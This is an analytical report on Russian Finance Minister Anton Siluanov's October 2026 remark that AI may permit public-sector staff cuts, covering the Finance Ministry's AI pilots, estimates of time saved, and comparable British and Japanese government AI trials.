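# Russian Finance Minister Anton Siluanov's statement that AI may reduce public-sector staff (October 2026)

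## What Siluanov said and whom it concerns

Anton Siluanov has been Russia's finance minister since 2011. In October 2026 he said that artificial intelligence, which his ministry and other government agencies already use for some of their work, makes it possible to talk about employing fewer people in the public sector. The news site Life.ru published the remark on 22 October, with a video. Russia was already cutting its civil service under presidential Decree 922 of October 2024, so a fall in state staff numbers in the coming years would not by itself show that AI had replaced anyone.

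### The remark

Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине* ("AI is already working at the Finance Ministry", 2026) quotes only one sentence from Siluanov, in which he called AI "such a help" already and said it was "really quite possible to talk about reducing public-sector numbers". According to Life.ru's paraphrase of his other remarks, AI is gradually becoming part of the authorities' daily work, though not as fast as one would like, and the Finance Ministry and other agencies now use it for certain tasks. Life.ru also noted that Siluanov had earlier thought it premature to hand the drafting of the state budget entirely to AI.

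Siluanov said it was possible to talk about reducing public-sector staff, but he did not propose a reduction. He gave no number of jobs and no deadline, named no agency that would shrink, and mentioned no draft decision.

He also did not specify what kind of reduction he meant. The Russian word he used, *chislennost*, means headcount. An agency can reduce its headcount by dismissing people, by not replacing those who retire or leave (attrition), or by removing vacant posts from its approved staff list, in which case everybody keeps their job. Officials may describe any of these as a staff cut, but they affect employees very differently.

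Siluanov's two main points are also in slight tension. If adoption is slower than he would like, AI's help so far is presumably patchy, yet he thought it sufficient to raise the subject of staffing. The two points are compatible if AI saves a lot of time in the few places where it works, or if he was thinking of what it will do later. The published remarks don't show which is the case. He also gave no measure of the hours saved, which is needed to argue that AI's help will allow for fewer staff.

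Life.ru did not report where or when Siluanov spoke, or what he had been asked. It tagged the article "Only on LIFE" and put its own copyright on the video, so the footage was probably its own rather than a pool recording or a ministry release. Siluanov said it was "really" (*deistvitelno*) possible to talk about cuts. Russian speakers often use that word to agree with something another person has just suggested, so perhaps a reporter brought up staff cuts and he agreed. This is a guess from a single word, but if it is right, the remark is less of a signal than it looks in a headline.

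### From a possibility to a warning

Six hours later the news site ABN24 published its own version, *В Минфине допустили сокращение числа госслужащих* (Ибрагимова, 2026). It followed Life.ru's text almost point by point and added no new facts, but nearly every change of wording made the message stronger. ABN24 wrote that Siluanov "warned" of a reduction, where Life.ru had written that he "allowed for" one, and that AI was entering government work "ever more actively" rather than "gradually". It also removed the quotation marks from the direct quotation and stated as fact that AI was "serious" support and that one could "quite justifiably" raise the question of cutting the public sector.

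ABN24 went further in the page title it set for browsers and search engines, where it promised to tell readers who was at risk. The article names no such group, and nothing Siluanov said identifies one. Ibragimova worked from the same few sentences, so the ABN24 story does not independently confirm the remark, and the only evidence for it is the Life.ru article and its video.

### Public sector or civil servants

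Siluanov spoke of the *gossektor*, the public sector, but the headlines in Life.ru and ABN24 used *gossluzhashchiye*, civil servants, which covers a very different number of people. The video caption on the Life.ru page used "public sector". ABN24's closing paraphrase also referred to civil servants, where Life.ru had written "public-sector workers".

A state civil servant holds a post in a federal or regional state body under the law on the civil service, and draws a salary from the federal or a regional budget. The category includes tax inspectors and specialists in ministry departments, but not a ministry's drivers and cleaners. It also excludes Siluanov, because Russian law puts ministers in a separate class of state office-holders.

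Municipal servants do similar work in city and district administrations. Russia's constitution separates local self-government from the state authorities, so these officials have their own law and are counted separately in the statistics. People commonly call them bureaucrats too, but a cut limited to state civil servants would not affect them.

The public sector includes both groups and everyone else the state or its institutions pay. Most of these people teach in state and municipal schools, treat patients in public hospitals, or work in libraries, museums and social services, and are not officials.

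Russia has roughly hundreds of thousands of state civil servants and fewer municipal ones, while the whole public sector employs well over ten million people. The headlines therefore concern less than a tenth of the people whom Siluanov's word covers. A 5% cut, a figure chosen only for illustration, would remove some tens of thousands of posts among state civil servants and more than half a million across the public sector. Many of the posts lost across the public sector would belong to teachers and medical staff, unless the government exempted schools and hospitals.

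The context favours the narrow reading, that Siluanov meant the state apparatus. All the AI use he described was in the Finance Ministry and other government agencies, and he gave no examples from schools or clinics. People also use *gossektor* loosely to mean the state apparatus. If he did so, the headline writers came closer to his meaning by changing the word, though they didn't tell readers they had changed it. The literal reading is still possible, because a finance minister looks at the whole public wage bill, most of which goes to people who are not civil servants. It is safest to treat the remark as being about the public sector, since that is the word he used, while noting that the only support he gave for it came from government offices.

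### Siluanov's new post

The remark appeared on 22 October, the day Siluanov became a deputy prime minister. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had proposed him for the post on Monday 19 October, keeping him as finance minister. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the nomination on 21 October and President Vladimir Putin signed the appointment the next day, according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин утвердил назначение Силуанова и Никитина вице-премьерами* (2026). The vote for Siluanov was unanimous, according to Life.ru's *Путин назначил Антона Силуанова вице-премьером — министром финансов РФ* (2026), and the decree, No. 768, took effect on signing. РИА Новости published *Путин назначил Силуанова на должность вице-премьера* (2026) at 10:33 that morning. Life.ru published the AI remark at 12:46, calling him only the finance minister. He may have made the remark before his appointment.

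From 2018 to 2020, Siluanov was both finance minister and first deputy prime minister, a rank above his current one of deputy prime minister. The October reshuffle created three other deputy prime ministers. One of them, Irina Okladnikova, took charge of the Government Office, the staff body that prepares decisions and papers for the prime minister and his deputies.

The official reasons for Siluanov's new post were financial. Mishustin's press secretary, Boris Belyakov, said the government needed to secure its financial stability, a balanced budget and efficient spending while external pressure was growing (Российская газета, *Курс на устойчивость*, 2026). The next day, Siluanov told the information service of Vesti, a state-owned news outlet, that there was now close attention to how efficiently the state used every budget rouble, and that the job was to find resources and then get results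 from them (Карпенко, *Силуанов объяснил изменения в финансовом блоке правительства*, 2026). Neither explanation, as reported, concerned AI or staffing.

The state of Russia's budget and labour market would give the government reasons to cut posts even without AI. In a written statement to the International Monetary Fund on 14 October, which Российская газета quoted at length, Siluanov made stronger public finances the priority of budget policy and listed budget consolidation among the means. The draft federal budget for 2027–2029 has a deficit of about 2% of GDP. A finance minister with these aims has reason to want a smaller payroll whether or not AI works well. The same statement described the Russian labour market as having reached full employment, and when workers are scarce, a government may also want to do more with the staff it has. Siluanov did not connect either point to his remark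 about AI, but both would need to be considered before attributing any later cuts to the technology.

His interest in AI goes beyond saving on salaries. In August he named automation and AI adoption among the new sources of growth for the Russian economy. At the end of October he chaired a strategy session on using AI in the ministry and its subordinate bodies, with the technology companies Sber and Yandex taking part. Век's *Силуанов обсудил со Сбером и Яндексом внедрение ИИ в работу Минфина* (2026), which draws on the ministry's website, covers at length what the tools should do but does not mention staff cuts.

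## The AI tools at the Finance Ministry

Siluanov said on 22 October that the ministry already used AI for certain tasks, but Life.ru did not list them. The most detailed description came ten days later from someone outside the ministry, Olga Borisova, who teaches corporate finance at the Financial University, a state university under the Russian government. In Голубничая's *От тестов к практике* (2026), she described three pilot projects and one planned tool to the news site ABN24.

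The ministry's own account, in a statement on its website about the strategy session Siluanov chaired at the end of October, is much shorter. РИА Новости's *Силуанов провел стратегическую сессию по применению ИИ в работе Минфина* (2026) quotes it at length. In the statement, Deputy Finance Minister Nikolai Begchin named two uses of AI that match the first two of Borisova's pilots, and referred to the rest only as "other work processes". The ministry therefore confirms that those two exist, but the description of how they work comes from Borisova. Researchers at her university are testing one of the tools with the ministry, so she is close to the work, but her employer also has an interest in its success.

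### Checking requests for new spending codes

All spending from Russia's federal budget carries a 20-digit code. Ten of those digits make up the "target expenditure item", which shows the programme and purpose of the spending. An agency that takes on a new kind of spending, such as a new subsidy, may need the Finance Ministry to create an item for it. The first pilot deals with applications for new items. These are narrower than budget requests, in which an agency asks for the money itself.

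The agency submits an application with supporting documents. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, then verifies and analyses them. Borisova did not list the individual checks, but they presumably include whether the papers are complete, whether a law or government decision authorises the spending, and whether an existing item would serve. Most of this means comparing a text with written rules, which suits current language models well.

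It is less clear who then makes the final decision. According to ABN24, the specialist keeps the right to decide in non-standard situations. Taken literally, this means the agent settles ordinary applications by itself. But www1.ru's *Минфин и Сбер договорились о сотрудничестве в области ИИ для управления бюджетным процессом* (2025) reports that when the ministry agreed in June 2025 to work with Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat language models, the plan was for ministry experts to keep the final decision on applications the AI had assessed. The two accounts are compatible if an employee formally signs off on every decision but studies only the cases the agent has set aside.

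That arrangement depends heavily on how well the agent recognises unusual cases. Sending a sound application to a specialist loses the ministry a few minutes, but treating a faulty one as ordinary may let it through without anyone reading it properly. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applications are faulty and the agent sorts 95% of the thousand correctly. It could have flagged all 50 faulty applications along with 50 sound ones, or it could have flagged none and let every faulty application through.

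The ministry had tried such tools before 2026. At the signing of the Sber agreement, Siluanov called an earlier pilot with an "intelligent agent" successful and said it had reduced the load on ministry staff by up to 70% in some cases during peak periods of the budget process. That agent may have been an early version of the current checker, though www1.ru does not identify its task. The 70% figure is a maximum, and the average reduction is unknown. The figure also measures only workload, so it does not show whether the agent did the work accurately.

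### Forecasting revenue

The ministry has to estimate its revenue before it can decide how much to spend or borrow. Russian law requires the estimate to be based on the government's economic forecast and the tax rules. If officials expect consumer spending and imports to grow, for example, they should also expect to collect more value-added tax (VAT).

In the second pilot, the ministry and researchers from the Financial University are testing models that forecast revenue from economic factors. The models estimate how revenue depends on these factors, presumably using past revenue figures. Borisova said that this dependence should be "logically explainable". The ministry plans to later display the results graphically and update them in real time.

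The requirement that officials can explain the result is sensible. A model can match past receipts closely for a bad reason, such as two series both rising with inflation, and such coincidences are more likely when there are only a few years of data. Changes in tax rules can also cause errors. Russia raised its standard VAT rate from 20% to 22% in January 2026, so a relationship learned from earlier years would give too low a figure unless someone had built the rate into the model. An official who can see which factors drive the estimate might catch such errors. Borisova did not describe what officials do in this process, but ministry staff presumably still choose the factors, reject relationships that make no economic sense and decide the budget figure.

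Oil and gas taxes depend heavily on the oil price and the exchange rate. If the model takes both from the government's economic forecast and that forecast is wrong, even a very good model will produce a wrong revenue estimate. AI could still help by updating the estimate quickly when prices move, which may be the purpose of the real-time version.

Accounts differ on how far the ministry has got with using AI in forecasting. On 1 October, Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to introduce AI models into the forecasting of federal revenue, citing its budget, tax and customs policy document for 2027–2029. At the session a few weeks later, Begchin said that AI was already in use for revenue forecasting, and on 1 November Borisova described models under test. Staff are probably running the models alongside their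 usual methods without yet relying on them for the official forecast, though the ministry may have moved from plan to use within a month. If staff are running both, they still do all their old forecasting work and also have to compare the results.

### Comparing requests for extra money

The third pilot concerns agencies' requests for additional budget allocations. The system is to compare each proposal with measures already in force, look for duplicates and analyse the history of the measures concerned. Its output is probably a note or a list of overlaps for the official who handles the request.

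Suppose one ministry asks for grants for small food producers while another already subsidises loans to the same firms. The two programmes may use different names and legal terms, so a keyword search could miss the connection. A language model that compares meaning is more likely to find it, particularly across more documents than one employee could remember. Finding the connection would not show that the second programme is wasteful, because the government may want to support the same firms in two ways, or the loans may not reach the smallest producers. Somebody has to judge whether it is wasteful, and that judgement is partly political.

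This could be the most valuable of the three projects for a finance minister even if it cut no jobs, because one duplicated programme can easily cost more than the salaries of the people who check for duplicates.

It is also the pilot with the least evidence behind it. Begchin did not name it, and ABN24 describes the AI's work in the future tense. The plan was already part of the June 2025 agreement, under which Sber and the ministry intended generative AI to assess applications in light of current projects and national priorities. They also wanted to build a multi-agent system on GigaChat, in which several AI agents divide up a larger job, to speed up budget approvals by preparing and checking data automatically. Sixteen months later, at the October session, Sber's representatives were still presenting their work on multi-agent systems for the larger tasks of the budget process. If the ministry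 had already been relying on such a system, Begchin would have had good reason to mention it.

### Passing documents to the right person

Borisova also said that the ministry plans to use an AI agent in its document handling, reducing the time for *rospis dokumentov* from 7 minutes to 2. The phrase probably refers to managers assigning documents to staff. In Russian offices, to "sign out" a document usually means to write an instruction on it saying who is to deal with it and by when. The phrase could also mean signing documents, but seven minutes is a long time for a signature and a reasonable time to read a letter and decide who should handle it.

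On that reading, the agent would identify the subject of an incoming letter and propose a department, an employee and a deadline. The manager would spend the remaining two minutes checking the proposal and correcting any errors.

The saving of five minutes per document is expected from a tool that the ministry has not yet introduced. Borisova did not say how many documents are involved or cite a trial to support the estimate. Misdirected letters would also need to be counted, because if one spends two days in the wrong department, the delay could outweigh the minutes saved on many others.

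She expected the ministry to direct the freed resources to more complex tasks. Siluanov used almost the same words at a meeting of G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in the United States, where he said that neural networks take over routine work and free resources for harder tasks, according to Говорит Москва's *Антон Силуанов сообщил о договорённостях стран G20 обмениваться данными по ИИ*. Both described a change in what employees do, which is a separate matter from how the time saved could lead to fewer posts.

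### The Treasury, customs and other agencies

The October session covered what Russian officials call the "Big Finance Ministry", meaning the ministry together with its subordinate bodies. Several of them presented tools of their own, according to РИА Новости:

- The Federal Treasury, which handles payments from the federal budget, reported on introducing AI into state procurement and on a platform of AI agents for analysing subsidies.
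- The federal property agency presented a system for analysing data about state-owned property.
- The Federal Assay Chamber, which supervises the trade in precious metals and stones, showed AI assistants for its inspection work.
- The alcohol and tobacco regulator showed assistants for providing public services.
- The Federal Tax Service showed assistants for paperwork and electronic documents.

The ministry was most definite about procurement, where the Treasury spoke of introducing AI. Прайм's *Моисеев: ИИ может стать решающим фактором по упрощению работы с контрактами* (2026) reported that Deputy Finance Minister Alexei Moiseev said on 21 September that AI could be the decisive factor in making the state contract system easier to use. In procurement, too, the ministry intended to leave the final decision to a person, according to Москва 24's *В Минфине РФ допустили применение ИИ в сфере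 закупок* (2026).

Borisova said the ministry would extend its AI projects to the tax service, the Treasury, the alcohol and tobacco regulator and the customs service, although the customs service is not in the ministry's list of presentations. She mentioned work on the tax service's main information system, on monitoring national projects (large state programmes with set targets), and on checking that importers pay VAT on goods from the Eurasian Economic Union. She did not say which agency would run which project.

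In the import project, AI could add to the state's work without taking over anybody's existing job. The union consists of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, and goods move between them without ordinary customs clearance. An importer normally declares the goods to the tax office and pays the VAT after they arrive, so the state cannot hold them at the border until the importer pays. To find those who don't pay, officials have to match declarations and payments with other evidence of the shipment. Software can do this for far more shipments than inspectors could by hand. The gain would mostly be more tax collected, and inspectors might have more suspicious cases to follow up.

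### Full use by the next budget cycle

At the session, Siluanov set a goal of fully using AI in the ministry's main activities by the next budget cycle. He presumably meant the 2028–2030 budget, which the government would prepare during 2027, because the 2027–2029 draft was already complete. That would leave the ministry less than a year. He did not define full use, and he said the ministry still had to set its priorities and identify the processes in which AI would have the greatest effect.

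He also said that AI should be more than an assistant and should provide a "second opinion". He named the analysis of state support measures, forecasts, work with documents and the handling of enquiries as possible uses. With a second opinion, an official would normally reach a view and then compare it with the AI's. This may improve the decision, but the official still does the original work and has one more thing to read. In the spending-code pilot, the agent looks at cases first and the specialist takes the difficult ones. This kind of tool is much more likely to reduce the hours a task needs, but its mistakes may go unnoticed.

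Siluanov's main condition was a high level of data security. The Finance Ministry works with unpublished budget plans, its subordinate bodies hold confidential tax and company records, and part of Russia's federal spending is secret. Employees could expose such material by sending it to a model on an outside company's servers, so the ministry will probably need to run the models on systems it controls or avoid using AI for the most sensitive work. Either choice could slow the programme. According to Borisova, the ministry is developing protection against cyberattacks, training staff and drafting rules on responsibility for decisions made with AI. These measures would also have to be in place within the year.

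Sber and Yandex brought more general products to the session. Зайнудинова's *Антон Силуанов: Минфин начнет полноценно применять ИИ к новому бюджетному циклу* (2026), in the magazine Эксперт, lists tools for writing briefing notes and reports, forecasting, checking information, comparing documents and analysing contracts. Office workers elsewhere already use language models for much of this, and employees across the ministry could probably adopt such tools faster than a specialised budget system. But the companies were showing what they could offer, and the article does not report a purchase.

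The table compares the stage of each main project as officials described it with the stage that Borisova gave.

| Project | Ministry and its agencies | Borisova |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requests for spending codes | In use | Pilot |
| Forecasting revenue | Planned on 1 October, in use by the end of the month | Pilot, with models under test |
| Comparing requests for extra money | Not named | Pilot, described in the future tense |
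| Passing documents to staff | Not named at the ministry itself | Planned |
| AI in state procurement | Treasury introducing it | Not named |
| Analysing subsidies | Treasury platform presented | Not named |
| Checking VAT on imports from the Eurasian Economic Union | Not named | Planned |

Officials said that only the first two were already in use at the ministry, and Borisova called both pilots. Both descriptions can be true, since a pilot can handle real applications. The ministry did not publish the number of users or the share of applications that pass through the system, so "in use" could mean anything from a few employees trying a tool to a whole department depending on it.

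None of these accounts gives an accuracy or error rate for any of the tools. The ministry could test revenue forecasting fairly easily by giving the model only the information available before an earlier year began, then comparing its forecast for that year with actual revenue and with the ministry's own forecast from the time. For the spending-code agent, specialists could check a random sample of the applications it had treated as ordinary and count the faulty ones. Checking only the applications it had passed to them would miss the most serious errors.

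## Time saved by AI and the number of posts

Olga Borisova, who described the ministry's pilots, expected an AI agent to cut the time for assigning a document from 7 minutes to 2. If it does, the official who assigned the documents still has the same post and salary. The post disappears only if a manager can give the rest of that official's work to colleagues and then decides to cut the post. Small savings spread over many people may never be enough to eliminate a post in any one office.

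### From minutes to posts

A simple formula estimates how much work a tool frees, counted in posts:

> posts' worth of time freed = staff × share of time spent on the task × share of that time saved × share of staff using the tool × share of the saving not absorbed by checking or new work

One "post's worth" is the working time of one full-time employee. Saved time is "absorbed" when employees spend it checking the tool's output, correcting its mistakes, or doing work that nobody would have done without the tool.

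Suppose a ministry has 1,000 staff, each of whom spends 10% of the working week assigning documents, and 60% of them use the agent. These figures are assumed. The share of time saved comes from Borisova's estimate: five minutes out of seven, or 71%. If nothing is absorbed, the result is:

> 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.71 × 0.60 ≈ 43 posts' worth of time

If checking and new work absorb half of the saving, about 21 remain.

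Because the terms multiply, one small term keeps the result small. If only a fifth of the staff used the agent, it would free working time equal to 14 posts. Even a perfect agent that everybody used could free the time of no more than 100 posts, because the task takes up only 10% of the staff's time.

For this task, 10% is probably much too high. It would mean that each of the 1,000 employees spends four hours of a 40-hour week assigning documents, or about 34 documents at seven minutes each. In most offices only managers assign documents. If 100 of the 1,000 employees do it and the other figures stay the same, the agent frees about 4 posts' worth of time instead of 43.

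The 71% presumably already accounts for the manager's check of the agent's proposal. To avoid counting that check twice, the last term, the absorbed share, should include only later work, such as retrieving a misdirected letter.

Even the full saving of 43 people's working time would be spread across the staff. Divided evenly, it comes to about an hour and three-quarters a week for each of 1,000 employees, or just under three hours if only the 600 users benefit. One user in 14 could leave if the other 13 used their saved time to do that person's remaining work. This is feasible if all 14 do similar work in one department, but much harder if, for example, one drafts rules on farm subsidies, another audits museums and a third works in a different city.

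Now suppose that 100 people in a single records office do nothing but assign documents. With the same tool and the same 60% use, the formula again gives a saving of 43 posts' worth of working time. But here the staff can easily pass documents to one another, so the office could run with 57 people. The effect on posts therefore depends heavily on whether the task is concentrated in a few jobs. An agency with large units doing one kind of processing, such as the tax service, can more easily use the saved hours to cut posts than a ministry full of specialists can.

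### The Government Office's 40 AI services

The Government Office has gone further with AI than most Russian state bodies have publicly described. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko ran the office until the October 2026 reshuffle. His press service announced in June that the office had successfully tested Russian AI services and would extend them to all its units, according to RT's *В аппарате правительства протестировали отечественные ИИ-сервисы* (2026). In the tests, staff used AI to check draft documents for excessive requirements, summarise case law, and predict where agencies would disagree over a draft.

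Three weeks later Grigorenko said there were 40 services and that the office was moving them from a pilot to full use (Кашеварова, *Григоренко рассказал, что в аппарате правительства РФ внедряют 40 сервисов с ИИ*, 2026). By mid-October he said they were working. He told Vesti that nothing was more effective than AI for analysis and finding information across many sources. He had also insisted on having a microphone in his office to feed a system that turns meetings into draft minutes (Белкин, *В аппарате правительства внедрили десятки ИИ-сервисов для ускорения работы*, 2026).

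The time AI saves on meeting minutes can shrink if an employee has to answer for their accuracy. Somebody used to take notes and write them up, whereas AI now produces the document at the press of a button. In July, Grigorenko himself asked who is responsible if the AI makes a mistake or leaves something out. He called this partly a psychological problem for staff and said that internal procedures had to change (Мамров, 2026, *Григоренко: донастройка процессов внедрения ИИ требует правильного восприятия*). If the office makes one employee responsible for the minutes, that person must either attend the meeting or check the recording whenever something looks wrong, so the office still saves typing time but may not save much of the time spent attending meetings.

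The size of the gain Grigorenko claimed is unclear. On 7 October, CNews's *Дмитрий Григоренко: Из-за внедрения ИИ эффективность работы аппарата Правительства показала двузначный рост* (2026) gave two incompatible figures for it. According to the headline, the office's efficiency had shown double-digit growth, but according to the article's first paragraph on his speech, AI had increased efficiency several-fold (*v razy*) since the office began introducing it a year earlier. Double-digit growth means between 10% and 99%, while a several-fold gain means at least a doubling.

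The Vesti interview eight days later may explain how the two got mixed up. In it, Grigorenko said that if AI handles all routine operations, efficiency and decision speed rise several-fold, while productivity grows by double digits. Speed and productivity can easily differ this much. If a draft waits one day for a legal summary instead of four, the decision comes several times faster, even if the lawyer saves only half an hour of work.

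Of these claims, only the one about productivity is directly relevant to staffing, and its range is very wide. A 10% rise in output per hour would cut the time needed for the same work by about 9%, while a 99% rise would cut it by about half. Grigorenko also attached the condition that AI handles all the routine operations, but he did not say how much of the office's work is routine.

In the interview he named no unit, task or period in which anyone had measured these gains, and he gave no hours or document counts from before and after. He did report that there were forty services, but these could save a great deal of time or very little, depending on how many people use them and for what. His statements are good evidence that the office uses AI and that its former head likes it, but his percentages cannot be used in the formula.

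In July he said that AI forces changes to organisational structure, because people can no longer process as much information as AI can. This is perhaps his most relevant remark for staffing, since departments have to regroup work before a post can become vacant. He did not mention smaller departments.

The government does plan to measure more of AI's effects. In July Grigorenko said officials had drawn up indicators of AI's effectiveness for 19 sectors, including public administration, with an emphasis on higher profits and revenue and lower costs (Капранов, *Григоренко: Разработаны показатели по внедрению ИИ для всех отраслей экономики*, 2026). A government subcommission considered the indicators for 2027–2030 at the end of September. They include target values and the bodies responsible for reaching them, and Grigorenko said they would let the state judge AI's real effect, not just the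 number of projects (Самусенко, *Григоренко: Национальный план по ИИ задает подход к внедрению технологии в РФ*, 2026).

Lower cost is the most natural of these measures for a ministry, since it earns no profit. Pay is a large part of an office's running costs, so an agency with a cost target would have a stronger reason to turn saved hours into fewer posts. It would also have a reason to credit AI with reductions it was going to make anyway.

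### The labour minister's 7.5%

Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov gave a more definite number at the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, saying that 7.5% of work functions could pass to AI. He added that he did not mean job cuts. According to Говорит Москва, he was talking about functions that an employer could take out of an employee's job and give to AI, allowing the employer to redistribute working time and raise productivity.

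The 7.5% is a share of functions, and functions take different amounts of time. Filling in a register and negotiating with a supplier might each count as one function, though the second takes far longer. If the 7.5% were also the share of working time, it would equal three hours of a 40-hour week. For 1,000 staff, that is 75 posts' worth of time if everybody used AI and none of the saved time was absorbed, or about 22 with the 60% use and half absorption assumed earlier. Kotyakov spoke of work in general, and the share could well be higher in government offices because so much of their work is reading and writing documents.

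Siluanov and Kotyakov both think AI can take over some of what employees do now. Kotyakov expects employers to give those employees other work, while Siluanov thought it possible to talk about having fewer of them. In a country with full employment, Kotyakov's expectation is easy to believe for the economy as a whole. But it doesn't rule out a smaller public sector, since staff the state no longer needs could find work elsewhere.

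### AI skills in civil-service job adverts

The consulting agency Rodionoff Group examined 321 Russian civil-service vacancies, 228 federal and 93 regional, and found that 135 (42.1%) listed some digital skill or knowledge as required or desirable. Only one required knowledge of AI. Two more mentioned AI among the duties without requiring any knowledge of it, according to CNews's *Госслужащим пока не нужен искусственный интеллект* (2026).

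Job adverts are not enough to support that article's headline, which is that civil servants don't need AI yet. Only 53 of the adverts mentioned Excel and 43 mentioned Word, yet nearly every new official will surely use a word processor. Agencies often leave out skills they take for granted or intend to teach. Some AI tools, such as the microphone in Grigorenko's office, also need hardly any skill.

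The study is still useful evidence about recruitment. If agencies were already rebuilding jobs around AI, with one person directing tools that do the work of several, some would probably be looking for people who can do that. One advert in 321 suggests that few have started. The sample covers only vacancies, so it provides little evidence about what existing staff do.

### British trials of an AI assistant

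Foreign governments have published better evidence than Russia has, and Britain's is the most detailed. Three British evaluations cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts and summarises text, searches an employee's files and writes up meetings, so it does much the same things as the Government Office's services.

The largest trial ran from October to December 2024 and gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees of 12 government bodies. A survey of users near the end received 7,115 replies. On average, respondents thought that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Respondents chose from ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts used the middle of each range to calculate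 the average. About 17% noticed no clear saving.

Nobody timed the work or compared it with that of staff who lacked Copilot. Respondents had to estimate how long a task would have taken without the tool, which is hard to do accurately. Most of them (82%) did not want to go back to working without it, and people who want to keep a tool may overestimate its benefits without meaning to.

Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* describes the saving as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. The figure matches 13 days for each of 20,000 employees, divided by about 230 working days a year. It expresses the time saved as full-time posts, but no department removed 1,130 posts. It is also probably too high as an estimate of time saved, because it applies the average from survey respondents, nearly all of whom used Copilot, to every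 licence holder. Only about 80% of licence holders were active users, and counting only them would lower the figure to about 900.

The organisers could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Users reported spending more time on strategic work, but nobody recorded how much. The last term of the formula is therefore unknown, and so is the trial's main lesson for staffing.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked these users to keep a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts used 300 diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses. The most common use was transcribing or summarising a meeting.

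The Department for Business and Trade made a serious attempt to count absorbed time in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It counted time as lost if an employee did not use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because Copilot was available. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes generating a picture for a presentation that did not need one. An ordinary survey might record a saving, because drawing the picture by hand would have taken an hour, but the department's method would record a loss of 15 minutes.

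After these corrections, Copilot still saved a little time on most tasks, and the most on written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. The analysts found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed users getting more done, but this finding rests on six people, who could easily have missed a modest improvement.

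The department also watched 11 employees do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results without knowing which group had produced them. This test does not rely on self-reporting, but with so few people, one fast or slow worker can change the result. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff made slides over seven minutes faster on average with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, which may have used up the time saved.

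The newest of the three evaluations, which the Department for Work and Pensions published in January 2026, added a large comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar employees without it, and used regression to adjust for differences in their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks (Department for Work and Pensions, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026).

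The figure of 19 minutes looks like an average over the eight tasks rather than their sum, because the estimates for two single tasks were higher (26 minutes for finding information and 25 for writing emails). Comparing it with the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey is therefore risky.

The comparison group makes the result more reliable, but the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the department had no data from before the trial. People who were already quick at searching and writing may have been keener to get a licence. The times were again the employees' own estimates. In interviews, users said they had spent the saved time on project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. Some also worried that AI would eventually lead to job losses.

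| Evaluation | People studied | How it measured time | Comparison with non-users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 survey replies from 20,000 licence holders | Users' estimates | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries from 1,000 licence holders | Users' estimates, less unused and extra work; 11 people observed | Five people in observed tasks, six in interviews | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |
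| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | Employees' estimates | Large survey, adjusted for differences | 19 minutes a day across eight tasks |

Both departments took part in the cross-government trial, and all three evaluations concern the same product in the same few months, so the evaluations are not independent confirmations.

The share of staff "using the tool" also depends heavily on how use is defined. The cross-government trial counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, which gave about 80%. At the business department, 64% of licence holders used it in an average week and 30% on an average working day. Replacing the 60% in the worked example with 30% would halve the result, from 43 posts' worth of time to 21.

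The British figures are at best a rough guide for Russia. Copilot's users got a general assistant for their existing jobs, whereas the Finance Ministry is building agents for particular steps of the budget process. Copilot's own agents became available partway through the cross-government trial, but the organisers left them out of the analysis. AI models have also improved much since early 2025, so a new trial might well find larger time savings and fewer errors to correct. But better models would not by themselves determine how departments use the time saved. No department reported removing a post because of Copilot in any of the three evaluations, but none of the trials was designed to test whether departments could do so.

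### Japan's trial with 180,000 officials

Japan began a much larger trial in May 2026, with about 180,000 government employees using Gennai, an AI system run by the country's Digital Agency. The agency wants officials without technical training to turn their working knowledge into "skills" that AI agents can use and other offices can share, according to デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). This could matter for staffing, because an office can cut a post more easily if it keeps the knowledge of the person who held it.

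The plan's stated purpose is to keep public services good while the population shrinks, and the Digital Agency says this requires rethinking organisational structures as well as working methods. *Government AI GENAI*, the agency's English-language description of the system, gives the aim as higher quality and efficiency through everyday use. The agency has not yet reported a measured saving.

The Japanese government expects to have fewer workers and wants AI to help it cope, while Siluanov said that using AI may lead to fewer staff. Russian agencies that cannot fill their vacancies may be in Japan's position. AI could help them manage without the missing people while the number of employees stays the same.

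### What AI costs

A finance minister also has to subtract the cost of the tools from any savings. The draft federal budget for 2027–2029 provides more than 35 billion roubles for the federal project "Artificial Intelligence": 8.7 billion in 2027, 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029, according to ПРАЙМ's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). That averages about 11.7 billion a year.

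If a civil servant costs the state 1.5 million roubles a year in pay and social contributions, the government would have to remove about 7,800 filled posts to save as much as the project costs in an average year. This comparison only shows scale, because the project supports AI development in Russia more widely and it would be unfair to expect savings on officials to pay for all of it. Agencies may also buy AI tools with budget money outside the 35 billion.

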